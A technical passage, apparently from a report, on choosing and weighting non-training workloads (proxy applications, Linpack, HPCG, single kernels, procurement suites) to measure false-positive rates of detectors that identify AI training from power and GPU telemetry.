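Benchmark designers remove anything that would make a speed comparison unfair or hard to repeat, which also removes much of what makes a real simulation's telemetry irregular. SPEC asked for codes that spend little time on input and output and follow a predictable path. For the successor suite, SPEC requires candidates to spend at least 95% of their core running time on computing or MPI communication, and normally at least 95% of their total time in their own code rather than in libraries.

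A real simulation stops regularly to save results and checkpoints, and power can drop across the site while it writes. Training runs can pause in the same way, so a detector might mistake a simulation for training, but most proxies cannot test this. The Exascale Computing Project has a separate proxy, MACSio, that only writes files. A tester could alternate it with a computing proxy, but the result would depend on the tester's guess about how often a real code writes.

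The cosmology code HACC calculates short-range gravity between particles and then uses a large three-dimensional Fourier transform for the long-range part. Its proxy, SWFFT, contains only the Fourier transform, so a detector would record one continuous activity instead of the alternating pattern that HACC produces.

Proxies often simulate something uniform, such as an evenly filled box of atoms. In a real simulation, one chip's region may contain far more atoms than another's, and chips with less work finish early. The site's total power then changes less sharply within each cycle, so a proxy's power cycles might be more distinct, and more like those of training, than its parent application's.

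Production codes often run their heaviest arithmetic through libraries tuned by the chip's manufacturer. On recent GPUs, these libraries can use the same matrix units that training uses. SPEC removes hardware-specific tuning from its codes, so the benchmark versions may draw less power on a GPU than production codes do.

**Run length.** The Tiny version of LBM would finish on one A100 in about 40 seconds at the peak speeds used above, only about 10 seconds longer than one of Rahman and Tajdari's windows. Real simulations run for hours or days. Testers who don't need an official SPEC score can increase the number of steps, which is better than running the program repeatedly because each run adds a start-up phase.

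These omissions can raise or lower the false-positive rate. A rhythm detector may flag a proxy that has perfectly even work and no pauses for files, but not its parent application. A proxy with only fast time steps may go unflagged, while its parent is flagged because it rebuilds a neighbour list or writes a small output file every second. A proxy's result therefore shouldn't be treated as either a worst case or a best case for the real application.

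### How closely proxies match their parents

Aaziz, Cook and colleagues have made the most detailed comparisons. In their 2020 paper, *A Methodology for Characterizing the Correspondence Between Real and Proxy Applications*, they compared four of the Exascale Computing Project's proxies with their parent applications. They ran each program five times on 128 CPU cores across eight machines. They recorded performance counters, which track processor events such as cache misses and floating-point instructions, and reduced these to a few combined measures that kept at least 90% of the variation. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the runs by similarity.

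On one type of Intel chip, the algorithm divided the runs into five groups, and three of the four proxies shared a group with their parents. Nekbone and Nek5000 landed in separate groups that joined at the next level up. On the other type, every pair shared a group. The order of similarity was the same on both:

| Parent and proxy | Field | Rank (1 = most similar) |
|---|---|---|
| SW4 and SW4lite | Earthquake waves | 1 |
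| HACC and SWFFT | Cosmology | 2 |
| LAMMPS and ExaMiniMD | Molecular dynamics | 3 |
| Nek5000 and Nekbone | Heat and fluid flow | 4 |

SW4lite unsurprisingly ranked first, since it is a stripped-down version of SW4. HACC and its proxy SWFFT ranked second even though SWFFT contains only one of HACC's phases, which suggests that the counters could not show how a program moves between phases.

Two other results weaken the case for relying on these comparisons. The researchers included Graph500, a program that searches networks of connected points, because they expected it not to resemble any of the simulations. It formed its own group, but at the next levels it merged with most of the simulations before SW4 did. When the researchers pooled data from both chips, LAMMPS ended up closer to Nekbone, a fluid-flow proxy, than to its own proxy. The two chips were successive generations from the same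 manufacturer. If similarity can change that much between them, it is risky to assume it carries over from CPU counters to GPU power.

Communication was harder to compare. Aaziz and colleagues report that the paired programs communicated in similar ways, but that programs written separately used different MPI operations for similar tasks. They concluded that they needed a better way to describe communication patterns. In a follow-up, *Exploring and Quantifying How Communication Behaviors in Proxies Relate to Real Applications*, they call the first attempt "less satisfactory" than the work on processor counters. This comparison matters most for a facility-level detector because it depends heavily on when chips communicate.

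A more basic problem is that the counters were totals for a whole run. Suppose one program alternates between half a second of arithmetic at 400 watts and half a second of memory traffic at 250 watts, while another does the same work but switches between the two every millisecond. Their totals are identical, and both average 325 watts, but only the first would show a one-second cycle on a facility meter. Memory telemetry has the same weakness, since a proxy can match its parent's cache-miss rate while using a tenth of the memory.

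Later work has not closed this gap. Chen, Aaziz and colleagues write in *Similarity Measurement for Proxy Application Fidelity* that there is no quantitative proof that proxies faithfully represent their parent applications. They applied several machine-learning similarity measures to a larger set of programs on Intel and IBM processors. Their poster lists as future work the analysis of time series in sliding windows, the kind of data most training detectors use.

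A tester could settle the question for a particular detector without a general theory of similarity. The four pairs are already known, so the tester could run each parent and proxy on the same GPUs with the same meter and compare the detector's scores. If the scores agree, the tester has some reason to use proxies for other applications in those fields. If they don't, the size of the disagreement shows how much uncertainty to add to results from proxies alone.

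### Power signatures of simulation codes

Researchers who identify programs from their power draw use data much closer to a detector's. In *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, Nazor, Hsu and colleagues (2014) collected 255 power traces from 13 workloads on four hardware platforms and found that a short list of features could accurately describe each workload's behaviour. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) applied power analysis to identifying what people run on supercomputers. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues see workload recognition as a way to monitor machines without intruding on the programs. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* covers the contrast between machine learning and simulation, which matters most for a training detector, but an average difference between the two would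 not give a false-positive rate.

Their methods could directly test whether proxies are good enough. A tester could train a recogniser only on the proxies' power traces, then run it on the parents' traces. If it labelled LAMMPS as ExaMiniMD and SW4 as SW4lite, the proxies would resemble their parents on the signal that matters. If it couldn't match them, a detector might also classify parent and proxy differently.

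Whether a proxy can stand in for the full application may depend on the length of the trace. Granados, Probst and colleagues, in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, point out that a signature for a whole trace can't be broken down into phases or used to recognise a new combination of familiar workloads. They instead cut the trace into phases and match each one to a known kernel or program, a method they evaluated on 388 traces from 21 benchmarks. For a detector that judges a few seconds at a time, SWFFT could be a fair stand-in for HACC during its Fourier transforms, provided these last as long as a window. Testing a detector that looks for a rhythm over several minutes requires the full sequence of phases, which a proxy for a single phase can't provide.

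### Full applications from procurement suites

Supercomputing centres face a similar problem when they buy a machine. A machine chosen using small tests such as Linpack and HPCG may be slow on the programs their users run, so many centres give manufacturers a suite of full applications. *Application-Driven Exascale* (Herten, Achilles et al., 2024) describes the suite used to buy JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. It has 16 applications from various fields, and the Jülich centre has released it as open source.

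These suites include much of what proxies leave out. The JUPITER suite includes GROMACS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, and ICON, a weather and climate model, both with their usual libraries and complicated sequences of phases. It also includes Megatron-LM, which trains large language models. A tester could record real simulations and real language-model training on the same machine, using the same system to launch jobs. The tester has to label each application separately, because the suite contains both positives and negatives.

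The same caution applies to NERSC-10, the next large machine at a US Department of Energy computing centre in Berkeley. Its benchmarks are workflows, in which several programs run in turn and pass data to each other, so they are useful for testing what happens when the type of work changes partway through a job. However, the suites overlap. DeepCAM is in both NERSC-10 and MLPerf HPC, and SOMA is in both the JUPITER suite and SPEChpc.

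PRACE's *Unified European Applications Benchmark Suite* is another source, with 13 full applications and public datasets large enough for big machines. Public data matter because an application's behaviour depends on its input. For example, a molecular dynamics run on a small protein and one on a whole virus can have very different step lengths. Two laboratories can therefore compare false-positive rates only if they use the same inputs.

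Full applications take much more work to run than proxies. A proxy may compile in minutes, while a full application needs the right libraries, a suitable dataset and often help from someone who knows the code. It is also harder to adjust, whereas a tester can easily change a proxy's problem size to bring its periodicity into the detector's search band. A procurement run is still a benchmark, which the manufacturer tunes to finish quickly, and its problems reflect the work of one centre rather than the job mix at the site where a regulator would use the detector.

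Proxies are better for finding which settings cause false positives, and full applications are better for checking whether those settings occur in real work. If a detector flags ExaMiniMD only when it rebuilds its neighbour lists once a second, the tester can look for GROMACS or LAMMPS runs that rebuild theirs at a similar rate. If no realistic run comes close, the false positive on the proxy is weak evidence that the detector would flag real molecular dynamics work.

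## Linpack and single-kernel tests

Proxy and full applications mix many kinds of work, so a false positive on one can have several causes. Linpack spends almost all its time multiplying matrices, and a single-kernel test runs one small computation in a loop. Neither trains a neural network, so both count as negatives on the technical and policy questions.

### How Linpack works

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. Petitet, Whaley and colleagues (2018), in *HPL*, specify a random, dense matrix A and 64-bit arithmetic. "Dense" means that almost no entries are zero, so the program can't skip any. HPL splits A into two triangular matrices, from which x is easy to calculate. It works through A in narrow blocks of columns called panels. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes the cycle for each one:

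1. One group of processes factors the panel. For each column, they find the largest remaining entry and move it into position, which keeps rounding errors small.
2. They broadcast the finished panel to the other processes.
3. The processes swap rows to match the new order and solve a small triangular system.
4. Each process updates its share of the remaining matrix by multiplying two blocks and subtracting the result. Nearly all the arithmetic happens here.

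HPL then moves on to the next panel. It usually starts factoring that panel before the current update has finished, a technique called look-ahead.

Like HPL, training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications with exchanges of data between chips. Both can occupy thousands of GPUs for hours and keep their arithmetic units busy. *First Experiences With Validating and Using the Cray Power Management Database Tool* (2014) explains that HPL performs more operations per value loaded from memory as the matrix grows.

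HPL differs from training mainly in that its steps get shorter as the run proceeds, while training steps take roughly the same amount of computation throughout. An HPL step takes about 2n²B operations, where n is the side of the remaining matrix and B is the width of a panel. When half the columns are finished, n has halved, so a step takes a quarter as many operations as the first.

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on 9,234 nodes (machines) of Aurora, a US supercomputer. The matrix had 28.8 million columns, divided into panels of 384 columns, and the average speed was 1.012 × 10^18 operations a second. These figures imply about 75,000 steps in 4.4 hours. The table assumes the speed was constant throughout the run.

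| Columns finished | Cost of a step, relative to the first | Length of a step | Share of the run elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.63 s | 0% |
| 25% | 56% | 0.35 s | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.16 s | 88% |
| 75% | 6% | 0.04 s | 98% |

In practice, the early steps are shorter than this and the late ones are longer. Goto and colleagues found that row swapping took longer than multiplication once the matrix became small.

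HPL's shrinking matrix would help only a detector that monitors the workload for a long time. In the first five minutes on Aurora, the step rate would rise by about 1%, which is too little to detect in a 30-second window. Kimpson and colleagues' test allows a rhythm to drift slowly, so this rise would not make it reject HPL either.

HPL's first steps on Aurora would repeat 1.6 to 2 times a second, near the top of Kimpson and colleagues' search band of 0.3–1.7 Hz. Adding nodes hardly changes this rate, because benchmark teams enlarge the matrix to fill the extra memory. Goto and colleagues' single-node run also starts with steps of about half a second. Doubling the panel width, however, would double the step length and move the early part of the run well inside the band, so testers should try several widths.

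### What the power traces show

A program's regular cycle may not appear in its power draw. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues ran HPL on one node with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The power trace has two flat stretches at about 695 W per GPU, one for each linear system solved. Each GPU's limit is 700 W, and idle GPUs drew 72.5 W. Look-ahead may explain the flatness, since it lets the GPUs keep multiplying matrices while other processors prepare the next panel.

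*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shape on a node of the Frontier supercomputer, with a short start, a long plateau and a brief tail. The GPUs ran at their 560 W limit and reduced their clock speed from 1,700 to about 1,240 MHz to stay within it. A detector that treats high power and a reduced clock speed as signs of training could therefore flag HPL.

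Vercellino and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 70B on the same cluster. After about three minutes of loading, power fluctuated rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data, and the fluctuations grew with the number of nodes. HPL's power draw was much steadier, which suggests that a detector that looks for this rhythm could distinguish the two workloads.

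The comparison probably makes HPL and training look easier to tell apart than they are. The fine-tuning job kept some of its data in CPU memory and gave each GPU one example at a time, so the GPUs were likely to pause more often than in a well-tuned training run. HPL ran on a single node, so it had no network delays. On a large machine, its power draw might dip at each step, especially late in the run.

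Faults can also add dips to the power trace. Engineers on ARCHER2, a British CPU supercomputer, saw sudden short drops in power during HPL runs and used them to find problem nodes, according to *Automated service monitoring in the deployment of ARCHER2* (2023). Linpack's settings change the trace too. *The L-CSC cluster* (2017) describes a version with one mode for maximum speed and another that gives up a little speed to save power. A suite should include both, since some supercomputing centres compete on efficiency.

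### Mixed-precision Linpack and HPCG

HPL-MxP solves the same type of problem but does most of the work in 16-bit or even 8-bit arithmetic, using the matrix units that training uses. It factors A approximately into L and U, then corrects the answer by iterative refinement:

r = b − Ax

solve LUd = r

x ← x + d

Here r is the remaining error, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, and d is the correction. The program repeats these lines until r is small enough, usually with a more elaborate method for finding d. The test matrix needs no row swaps, so HPL-MxP also communicates less than HPL.

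On Frontier, McDaniel and colleagues found that the GPUs drew about as much power in HPL-MxP as in HPL, but for a much shorter time. Average energy per node was 179.9 kilojoules for HPL and 38.5 kilojoules for HPL-MxP. Four GPUs at their limit draw 2.24 kW, so a plateau at that limit can have lasted at most about 80 seconds for HPL and 17 seconds for HPL-MxP. The HPL-MxP plateau is therefore shorter than one of Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows. McDaniel and colleagues used the same matrix size for both programs, but someone testing a detector should use a larger one for HPL-MxP so that the plateau lasts longer.

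Refinement gives the run a second phase, whose length depends on the matrix. The HPL-MxP results in *SAKURAONE* (2026), from a 768-GPU cluster in Japan, imply a run of about 52 seconds, 37% of it outside the factorisation. A larger matrix reduces that share because the work of factorisation grows with the cube of the matrix's side, while each round of refinement grows only with the square. On Aurora, the CPUs do the refinement, so GPU power should fall at the end of the run. Training has no equivalent phase, so this one could help a detector tell the two apart, but a short recording could miss it.

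HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) tests the opposite extreme. Its matrix is sparse (almost all entries are zero), and it improves a guess repeatedly instead of factoring the matrix. Each iteration combines sparse matrix products, a solver that moves between fine and coarse grids, and sums over all processes. *Understanding HPC Benchmark Performance on Intel Broadwell and Cascade Lake Processors* (2020) explains that memory bandwidth should limit its speed. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) reports that Aurora reached 5.6 × 10^15 operations a second on 4,096 nodes. That is about 1/80 of HPL's speed per node. Testers should follow *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) and choose a problem much larger than the processors' caches, or memory bandwidth will no longer be the limit.

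The measured power trace closest to HPCG's is for HPG-MxP, a related sparse benchmark that McDaniel and colleagues ran on AMD MI300A chips. Power was high while the solver ran and dipped slightly during communication. HPCG may behave similarly, though its traces could differ because it uses only 64-bit arithmetic.

Running all three programs helps explain a false positive. If a detector flags HPL-MxP but not HPL, low-precision arithmetic is the likely cause, though HPL-MxP's lack of row swaps could also be the cause. If it flags only HPCG, it may be misclassifying memory-limited work as an optimiser update.

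### What single kernels can test

Single kernels narrow down the cause further. The kernels in published detector tests already cover the main types, and their value is mostly diagnostic.

| Kernel | What it mainly uses | What a false positive would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Arithmetic units | The detector treats dense arithmetic as training |
| Fourier transform | Memory, and the network if several chips share the transform | The detector reacts to data movement |
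| Sparse matrix product | Memory, with irregular reads | The detector mistakes memory-limited work for an optimiser update |

In a single-kernel test, a tester can change one thing at a time, such as by running the same multiplication in 16-bit and then 64-bit arithmetic. The result also rules out some explanations. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses features that don't depend on the signal's absolute size, so if it flagged a multiplication loop, high power alone could not be the reason.

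Kernels can also produce a periodic load. McDaniel and colleagues switched an arithmetic kernel on and off at fixed intervals, starting each active period on all GPUs at the same time. They did this to study power sensors, but someone testing a detector could vary the interval to find which values cause false positives.

In the same experiment, with one second on and one second off, the built-in power reading on Frontier's GPUs never completed the change between idle and full power, because it averages over several seconds. A node-level sensor that refreshed every 100 milliseconds often missed faster changes. A detector might therefore pass a kernel test only because its sensor smoothed out the rhythm.

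### What they leave out

A looped kernel has no phases, so it cannot reproduce the transitions between them, which can matter as much as the phases themselves. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang et al., 2026) found that GPUs often briefly exceed their power rating when they switch from light to heavy arithmetic. Testing the light and heavy kernels separately would miss these spikes.

Jain and colleagues also recorded LSMS, a materials simulation that uses the GPU only to invert matrices. Each iteration lasts tens of seconds, and the GPU is nearly idle for most of that time, then works in short bursts. A test that looped the matrix inversion would keep the GPU busy throughout, so it could miss false positives caused by the bursts. *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025) also describes drops in GPU power between LSMS iterations, when work moves from the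 GPU to the CPU.

Even Linpack does more than run its main kernel, matrix multiplication. *SAKURAONE* (2025) reports 43.3 trillion operations a second per GPU for HPL, compared with 55.3 trillion for matrix multiplication alone. A single kernel also doesn't always draw the most power. Vercellino and colleagues measured 668 W per GPU with gpu-burn, a stress test built on matrix operations, 27 W less than with HPL. A kernel result can therefore explain a false positive, but it shouldn't count towards the false-positive rate for real applications.

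### Scoring the worst case

Linpack is rare on a working supercomputer. Goto and colleagues report that nobody submitted another full-machine Linpack result from Aurora after November 2024, when the machine entered production and its time went to science. Ten 4.4-hour Linpack runs would take only 0.5% of a year. Everyday programs also do less dense arithmetic than Linpack. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020) analysed a year of jobs on Japan's K computer and estimated that special hardware for matrix multiplication could, at best, have halved the machine time those jobs needed.

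A false-positive rate weighted by use would hide a complete failure on Linpack. Suppose a detector flags every Linpack run and 1% of other work. If Linpack takes 0.5% of a site's computing time, the overall rate is about 1.5% (0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 100%). A detector that flagged 1.5% of each program's runs would have the same overall rate, but its operators could not predict which runs it would flag.

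Linpack, HPL-MxP and HPCG should instead go in a separate worst-case column that lists the settings tested and the highest share of runs flagged at any one of them. A flagged program then stays visible however many others pass. But chance can inflate a maximum. With 30 settings, ten independent runs of each and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one setting will show a rate of 10% or more is about 95%. Testers should repeat any flagged setting with new runs and use only those runs for the column.

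Linpack is arguably not an oddity, because it is commonly run on new machines, when an inspector may well be watching. Engineers use it to check that a machine is stable under continuous load. The buyers of LEONARDO, a supercomputer in Italy, used HPL and HPCG when procuring it, according to *LEONARDO* (2023), and ARCHER2's engineers ran HPL in initial testing and again for the Top500. AI companies' clusters may need the same tests. For example, the Japanese cluster that ran all three benchmarks is used to develop language models.

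If Linpack took 30% of a new cluster's time, the detector in the example would have a false-positive rate of about 31%. Inspectors couldn't always dismiss the runs behind these alarms as too small to be training runs. Aurora's HPL-MxP run took about three hours and performed 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is more than the lowest EU threshold for training compute.

This is a good reason to give Linpack more weight during commissioning, but not in the everyday average. Reporting the commissioning result in a separate column would let a regulator apply it to new clusters without distorting the rate for established ones. Operators could also tell inspectors about Linpack runs in advance, including the matrix size, panel width and expected duration.

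Acceptance runs could also distort a threshold set on a facility's own training-free recordings, because the first such recordings on a new cluster may well be of Linpack. If Linpack scores high, the threshold will be too high and the detector may miss training. If it scores low, ordinary work may later set off false alarms. The verifier should therefore set the threshold again after the cluster begins normal work.

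## Choosing, weighting and running the mix

A tester can choose programs for the mix by listing those that a site could run, recording each one with the detector's own sensors, and using the recordings to find gaps and duplicates. This works better than pooling every program from these benchmark suites, which would include some programs twice, miss some kinds of work, and set the proportions by what benchmark designers happened to package. Setting the proportions properly is a separate problem that requires data from real sites.

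### Finding gaps and duplicates

The tester can start a list of programs from the application names in supercomputing centres' job logs and the benchmark suites those centres use when buying machines. For commercial sites, the tester adds inference, rendering and data processing. The tester then runs each program briefly and calculates the same numbers from its telemetry as the detector would. Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses 166 numbers per window.

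Computer architects have dealt with a similar problem. SPEC CPU2006 is a suite of 29 programs for measuring processors, and researchers who simulate new chips rarely have time to run them all. Phansalkar, Joshi and John (2007), in *Analysis of Redundancy and Application Balance in the SPEC CPU2006 Benchmark Suite*, looked for a smaller set that would give nearly the same answer. They measured six characteristics, such as cache misses per instruction, on five machines, which gave them 30 numbers for each program. They then took four steps:

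1. **Put the numbers on one scale.** They subtracted each number's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that large units did not count for more than small ones.
2. **Combine overlapping numbers.** Principal component analysis replaces the original numbers with weighted sums of them, Z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₃₀x₃₀. The first component is the sum that varies most between programs. Each later one varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They kept the components that varied at least as much as one original number. For the 12 integer programs, this left seven components, with 94% of the variation.
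3. **Merge similar programs.** Clustering begins with every program in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree.
4. **Cut the tree.** They chose how many groups to keep and took the program nearest the centre of each.

Principal component analysis matters for detectors because many telemetry signals overlap. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer. A job's average GPU utilisation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its power draw and 0.77 with its temperature. Without principal component analysis, a tester using all three metrics would count GPU activity three times.

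Phansalkar and colleagues used six of the 12 integer programs to estimate the full set's average speed-up on eight commercial computers, with an average error of 3.8% and a maximum of 8%. With eight of the 17 floating-point programs, the average error was 7% and the maximum was 12%.

A false-positive rate is more sensitive than an average speed to the choice of programs, because it can depend on very few of them. If a detector flags one program out of 20, dropping that program changes the rate from 5% to zero. A learned detector can also put two similar programs on opposite sides of its threshold. The tester should therefore drop one of two similar programs only when both score far from the threshold on the same side.

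Clustering also shows why scientific field is a poor guide to a suite's coverage. SPEC CPU2006 has no chip-design programs, although earlier versions did. Phansalkar and colleagues measured the old programs and found that they behaved much like a pathfinding program and a file compressor in the new suite. Yet the new suite's four programs from engineering and operational research differed significantly from each other.

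Comparing workloads by GPU power also produces unexpected matches. Jain and colleagues described 18 workloads by how much time each spent at different power levels, then looked for the closest match to each program outside the set. The closest match to inference with the language model Qwen1.5-MoE was MILC, a particle-physics simulation. When they compared use of the arithmetic units and memory instead, it was DeePMD, which applies neural networks to molecular dynamics.

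Whether two programs count as similar therefore depends on the features used to compare them, and the tester should use those of the detector under test. Jain and colleagues' power measure ignores the order of the readings, so two programs with very different rhythms could look identical. A suite chosen with that measure could leave large gaps in a test of Kimpson and colleagues' facility detector, which uses only rhythm.

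A large distance between a program and its nearest neighbour can indicate a gap in the suite. Jain and colleagues predicted each program's power peaks from those of its nearest neighbour, and the errors grew with the distance between the two. They concluded that their set needed more workloads wherever that distance exceeded 0.1 on their scale, which measures the angle between two sets of features. Nobody has worked out such a limit for a training detector, but a tester could estimate one by checking how often the detector gives neighbours at each distance the same verdict.

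### From stratum rates to a site's rate

A suite chosen for variety contains more unusual programs than a real site would run. Phansalkar and colleagues warn against treating the mix in a reduced suite as the mix of real-world work. To correct for this, the tester sorts the programs into strata, measures each stratum's false-positive rate, and weights it by the site's share of that kind of work:

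site's false-positive rate = sum over strata of (site share × stratum's false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of windows from solvers that behave like training, and 0.5% of windows from everything else.

| | Solvers' share | Contribution of solvers | Contribution of the rest | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 5% | 0.05 × 20% = 1% | 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.475% | 1.5% |
| Real site | 40% | 0.40 × 20% = 8% | 0.60 × 0.5% = 0.3% | 8.3% |

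Both rows use the same detector. A regulator who relied on the suite's 1.5% would get more than five times the expected number of false positives at this site.

Each workload's weight must be its share of the time spent on negative workloads only. If a site spends 50% of its time on training, 20% on solvers and 30% on other work, the solvers' weight is 20/50, or 40%.

Strata work best when the detector flags all the programs in a stratum at similar rates and the site can tell how much of its work falls into each stratum. Clustering tends to group programs with similar rates, but the site may be unable to measure each group's share of its work, because a job log may record only an application's name. Categories such as "molecular dynamics" are easier to find in a log, but may combine programs with very different rates. A reasonable compromise is to start with types of computation and split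 any type whose programs have very different rates. Within a stratum, the tester should average over applications rather than windows, or a few long runs could dominate the result.

Some of a site's work will not fit any stratum. If the strata cover 90% of the work and have a weighted false-positive rate of 2%, the site's overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, depending on how much of the remaining 10% the detector wrongly flags. The uncovered share therefore needs to appear next to the rate.

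### Where site shares come from

The scheduler on a large shared cluster logs each job's start time, end time and nodes. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, combined a year of these logs from the Summit supercomputer with power readings that every node recorded once a second. They averaged the readings taken during each job over ten-second intervals and across the job's nodes, into a single power profile. They then calculated 186 features from each profile, used a neural network to reduce these to 10, and clustered more than 60,000 jobs.

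The size of each cluster could serve as a site share even if nobody knows which programs the jobs ran. But ten-second averages hide a cycle that repeats every second, so these clusters can't be used to measure how much of Summit's work has a training-like rhythm. The original one-second readings would help only a little, because they can't reliably record cycles faster than 0.5 a second, and Kimpson and colleagues search between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.

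Other studies could supply shares for more machines and years. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyses over 840,000 Summit jobs. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) uses a year of scheduler logs and GPU telemetry from a working supercomputer. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) covers machines funded by the US National Science Foundation.

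Tang and colleagues list more public datasets, including cluster logs from Google and Microsoft, but labels are scarce. In their own MIT Supercloud dataset, only about 2 GB of more than 2 TB comes from labelled jobs. Much of the public data also comes from academic and government machines, so it is weak evidence of the mix at an AI company.

**Jobs, node-hours and energy.** Each workload's share of a site's mix depends on whether the tester counts jobs, node-hours or energy. Cankur and colleagues analysed 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from March 2025. About 85% ran on a single node, for an average of about 55 minutes, while multi-node jobs typically averaged about two hours. If every multi-node job had used just two nodes, single-node jobs would have accounted for about 56% of the node-hours. Their real share must have been lower, because many jobs used more than two nodes.

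| What the error rate counts | Suitable weight |
|---|---|
| Flagged jobs | Number of jobs |
| Flagged windows from a sensor on each node | Node-hours |
| Alarms from a facility power meter | Energy, as a rough guide |

Suppose solvers make up 10% of a site's jobs but 40% of its node-hours, and the false-positive rate is 20% for solvers and 0.5% for other workloads, whether measured by job or by window. The detector would flag about 2.5% of jobs but 8.3% of windows. Both rates are correct, but an inspector who investigates whole jobs needs the per-job rate.

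Weighting by energy is only a rough guide for a facility meter because the detector uses the combined power of all running jobs. Adding together recorded power traces, in combinations taken from the logs and with random start times, would be more accurate. Weighting by energy also changes how much each type of program counts. On Perlmutter, jobs limited by memory speed tended to use more energy per GPU-hour than jobs limited by arithmetic.

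Published shares may also leave out work that matters for testing a detector. Cankur and colleagues excluded jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs with average GPU utilisation below 1%. These exclusions make sense for studying how researchers use a machine, but they could remove the Linpack runs that staff use to check a new system, and very short jobs, which may consist mostly of start-up.

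If an operator cannot or will not provide exact shares, the tester can calculate the rate for a plausible range of shares. If solvers account for 20% to 40% of the work in the earlier example, the site's rate is between 4.4% and 8.3%.

### Settings that change a trace

Each application needs several recordings because its settings can change its telemetry as much as switching to another program would.

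| Setting | How it can change the trace | Values in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Changes the length of each step and the time spent communicating | 1, 4, 16 or 64 |
| Chip model | Changes speed, power limits and sensors | 3 |
| Precision | Changes which arithmetic units the program uses | 2 |
| Problem size | Can shift the bottleneck between memory and arithmetic | 3 |
| Power or clock limit | Can slow each step and flatten peaks | 3 |
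| Shared nodes | Adds other users' programs to the reading | Yes or no |
| Run phase | Start-up, computing and file writing differ | All phases, from one recording |

Jain and colleagues found that limiting an AMD GPU's clock to 1,300 MHz instead of 2,100 MHz made DeePMD take 34% longer but had little effect on the materials code LSMS. The same slowdown would reduce a program's rate from two steps a second to about 1.5, moving it into Kimpson and colleagues' search band. They also found that MILC was limited by memory and rarely drew much power on a small problem, but used arithmetic and memory more evenly and drew more power on a larger one.

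Implementation can matter as much as any setting. Jain and colleagues ran two versions of PageRank, which ranks the points in a network, on the same data. Arithmetic limited one version and memory limited the other. If two versions differ that much in the features the detector uses, the tester should treat them as separate applications.

Production jobs also use GPUs less steadily than most benchmarks do. On Perlmutter, 44% of jobs used only the 64-bit arithmetic units, and on average their GPUs were running a kernel just 36% of the time. Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues likewise found a large gap between average and peak power at NERSC, which runs Perlmutter. A suite should therefore include runs with slow data loading, frequent file writing or long stretches of CPU work.

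In Cankur and colleagues' study, GPU jobs on Perlmutter always got whole nodes, but 12% of the single-node jobs used only one of their four GPUs. A meter on such a node would record one active GPU and three idle ones, a condition that benchmark teams have little reason to test. The study also found that 18% of the jobs used both the 64-bit units and the matrix units that training relies on. The researchers did not identify the programs, so some of these jobs may have been training, but the suite should still include simulations that use the matrix units.

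The values in the table give 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations for each application, or 17,280 for a suite of 40. Recording each combination once in a ten-minute run would take about 61,000 GPU-hours.

Software testers often avoid this problem with pairwise testing, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one run. For the settings above, 12 runs per application are enough. Every chip model then appears with every problem size, every power limit and so on. However, pairwise testing can miss a false positive that occurs only when three particular settings coincide.

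Pairwise runs are good for finding problems but not for estimating how common those problems are, because the runs test rare settings as much as common ones. To estimate the false-positive rate, the tester should draw a second set of runs at random, choosing each setting as often as the site's users do. The pairwise runs belong in the worst-case column, along with any extra runs that follow up a high score. Those extra runs would inflate the average because the tester chose them for looking suspicious.

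Each application should also run on several days, since a detector's false-positive rate on idle GPUs and text generation can vary between days. Kimpson used separate days for fitting, setting the threshold and testing. A suite could do the same, so that conditions on one day can't make the detector look better than it is.

### Withheld applications and updates

If developers know every application in a suite, they can fit their detectors to those applications, which lowers the measured false-positive rate even if the detectors perform no better on other applications. The tester should withhold some applications from every stratum and calculate a separate weighted rate for them. A detector with a 1% rate on the public applications and a 6% rate on the withheld ones has probably been fitted too closely to the public ones.

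Testers can't keep the withheld set fully secret, because many scientific codes are public and developers can guess which ones a tester would choose. Testers can still keep the exact selection, inputs and settings private. But developers learn a little about the withheld set from each result, and after enough attempts they can tune a detector to it. Testers can slow this by limiting submissions and reporting only overall rates. They can also publish some withheld applications at each update and replace them with new ones.

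Every version of the suite also needs some ordinary training runs, because a broken detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. Kimpson produced this kind of failure by fitting a monitor only to text generation, then setting its threshold on both text generation and idle time. Idle time differed so much from the data used to fit the monitor that the threshold ended up far too high. In the test, the monitor raised no alarms on declared text generation or idle time, but it flagged only 0.17% of windows from undisguised training, compared with 100% for the correctly fitted monitor.

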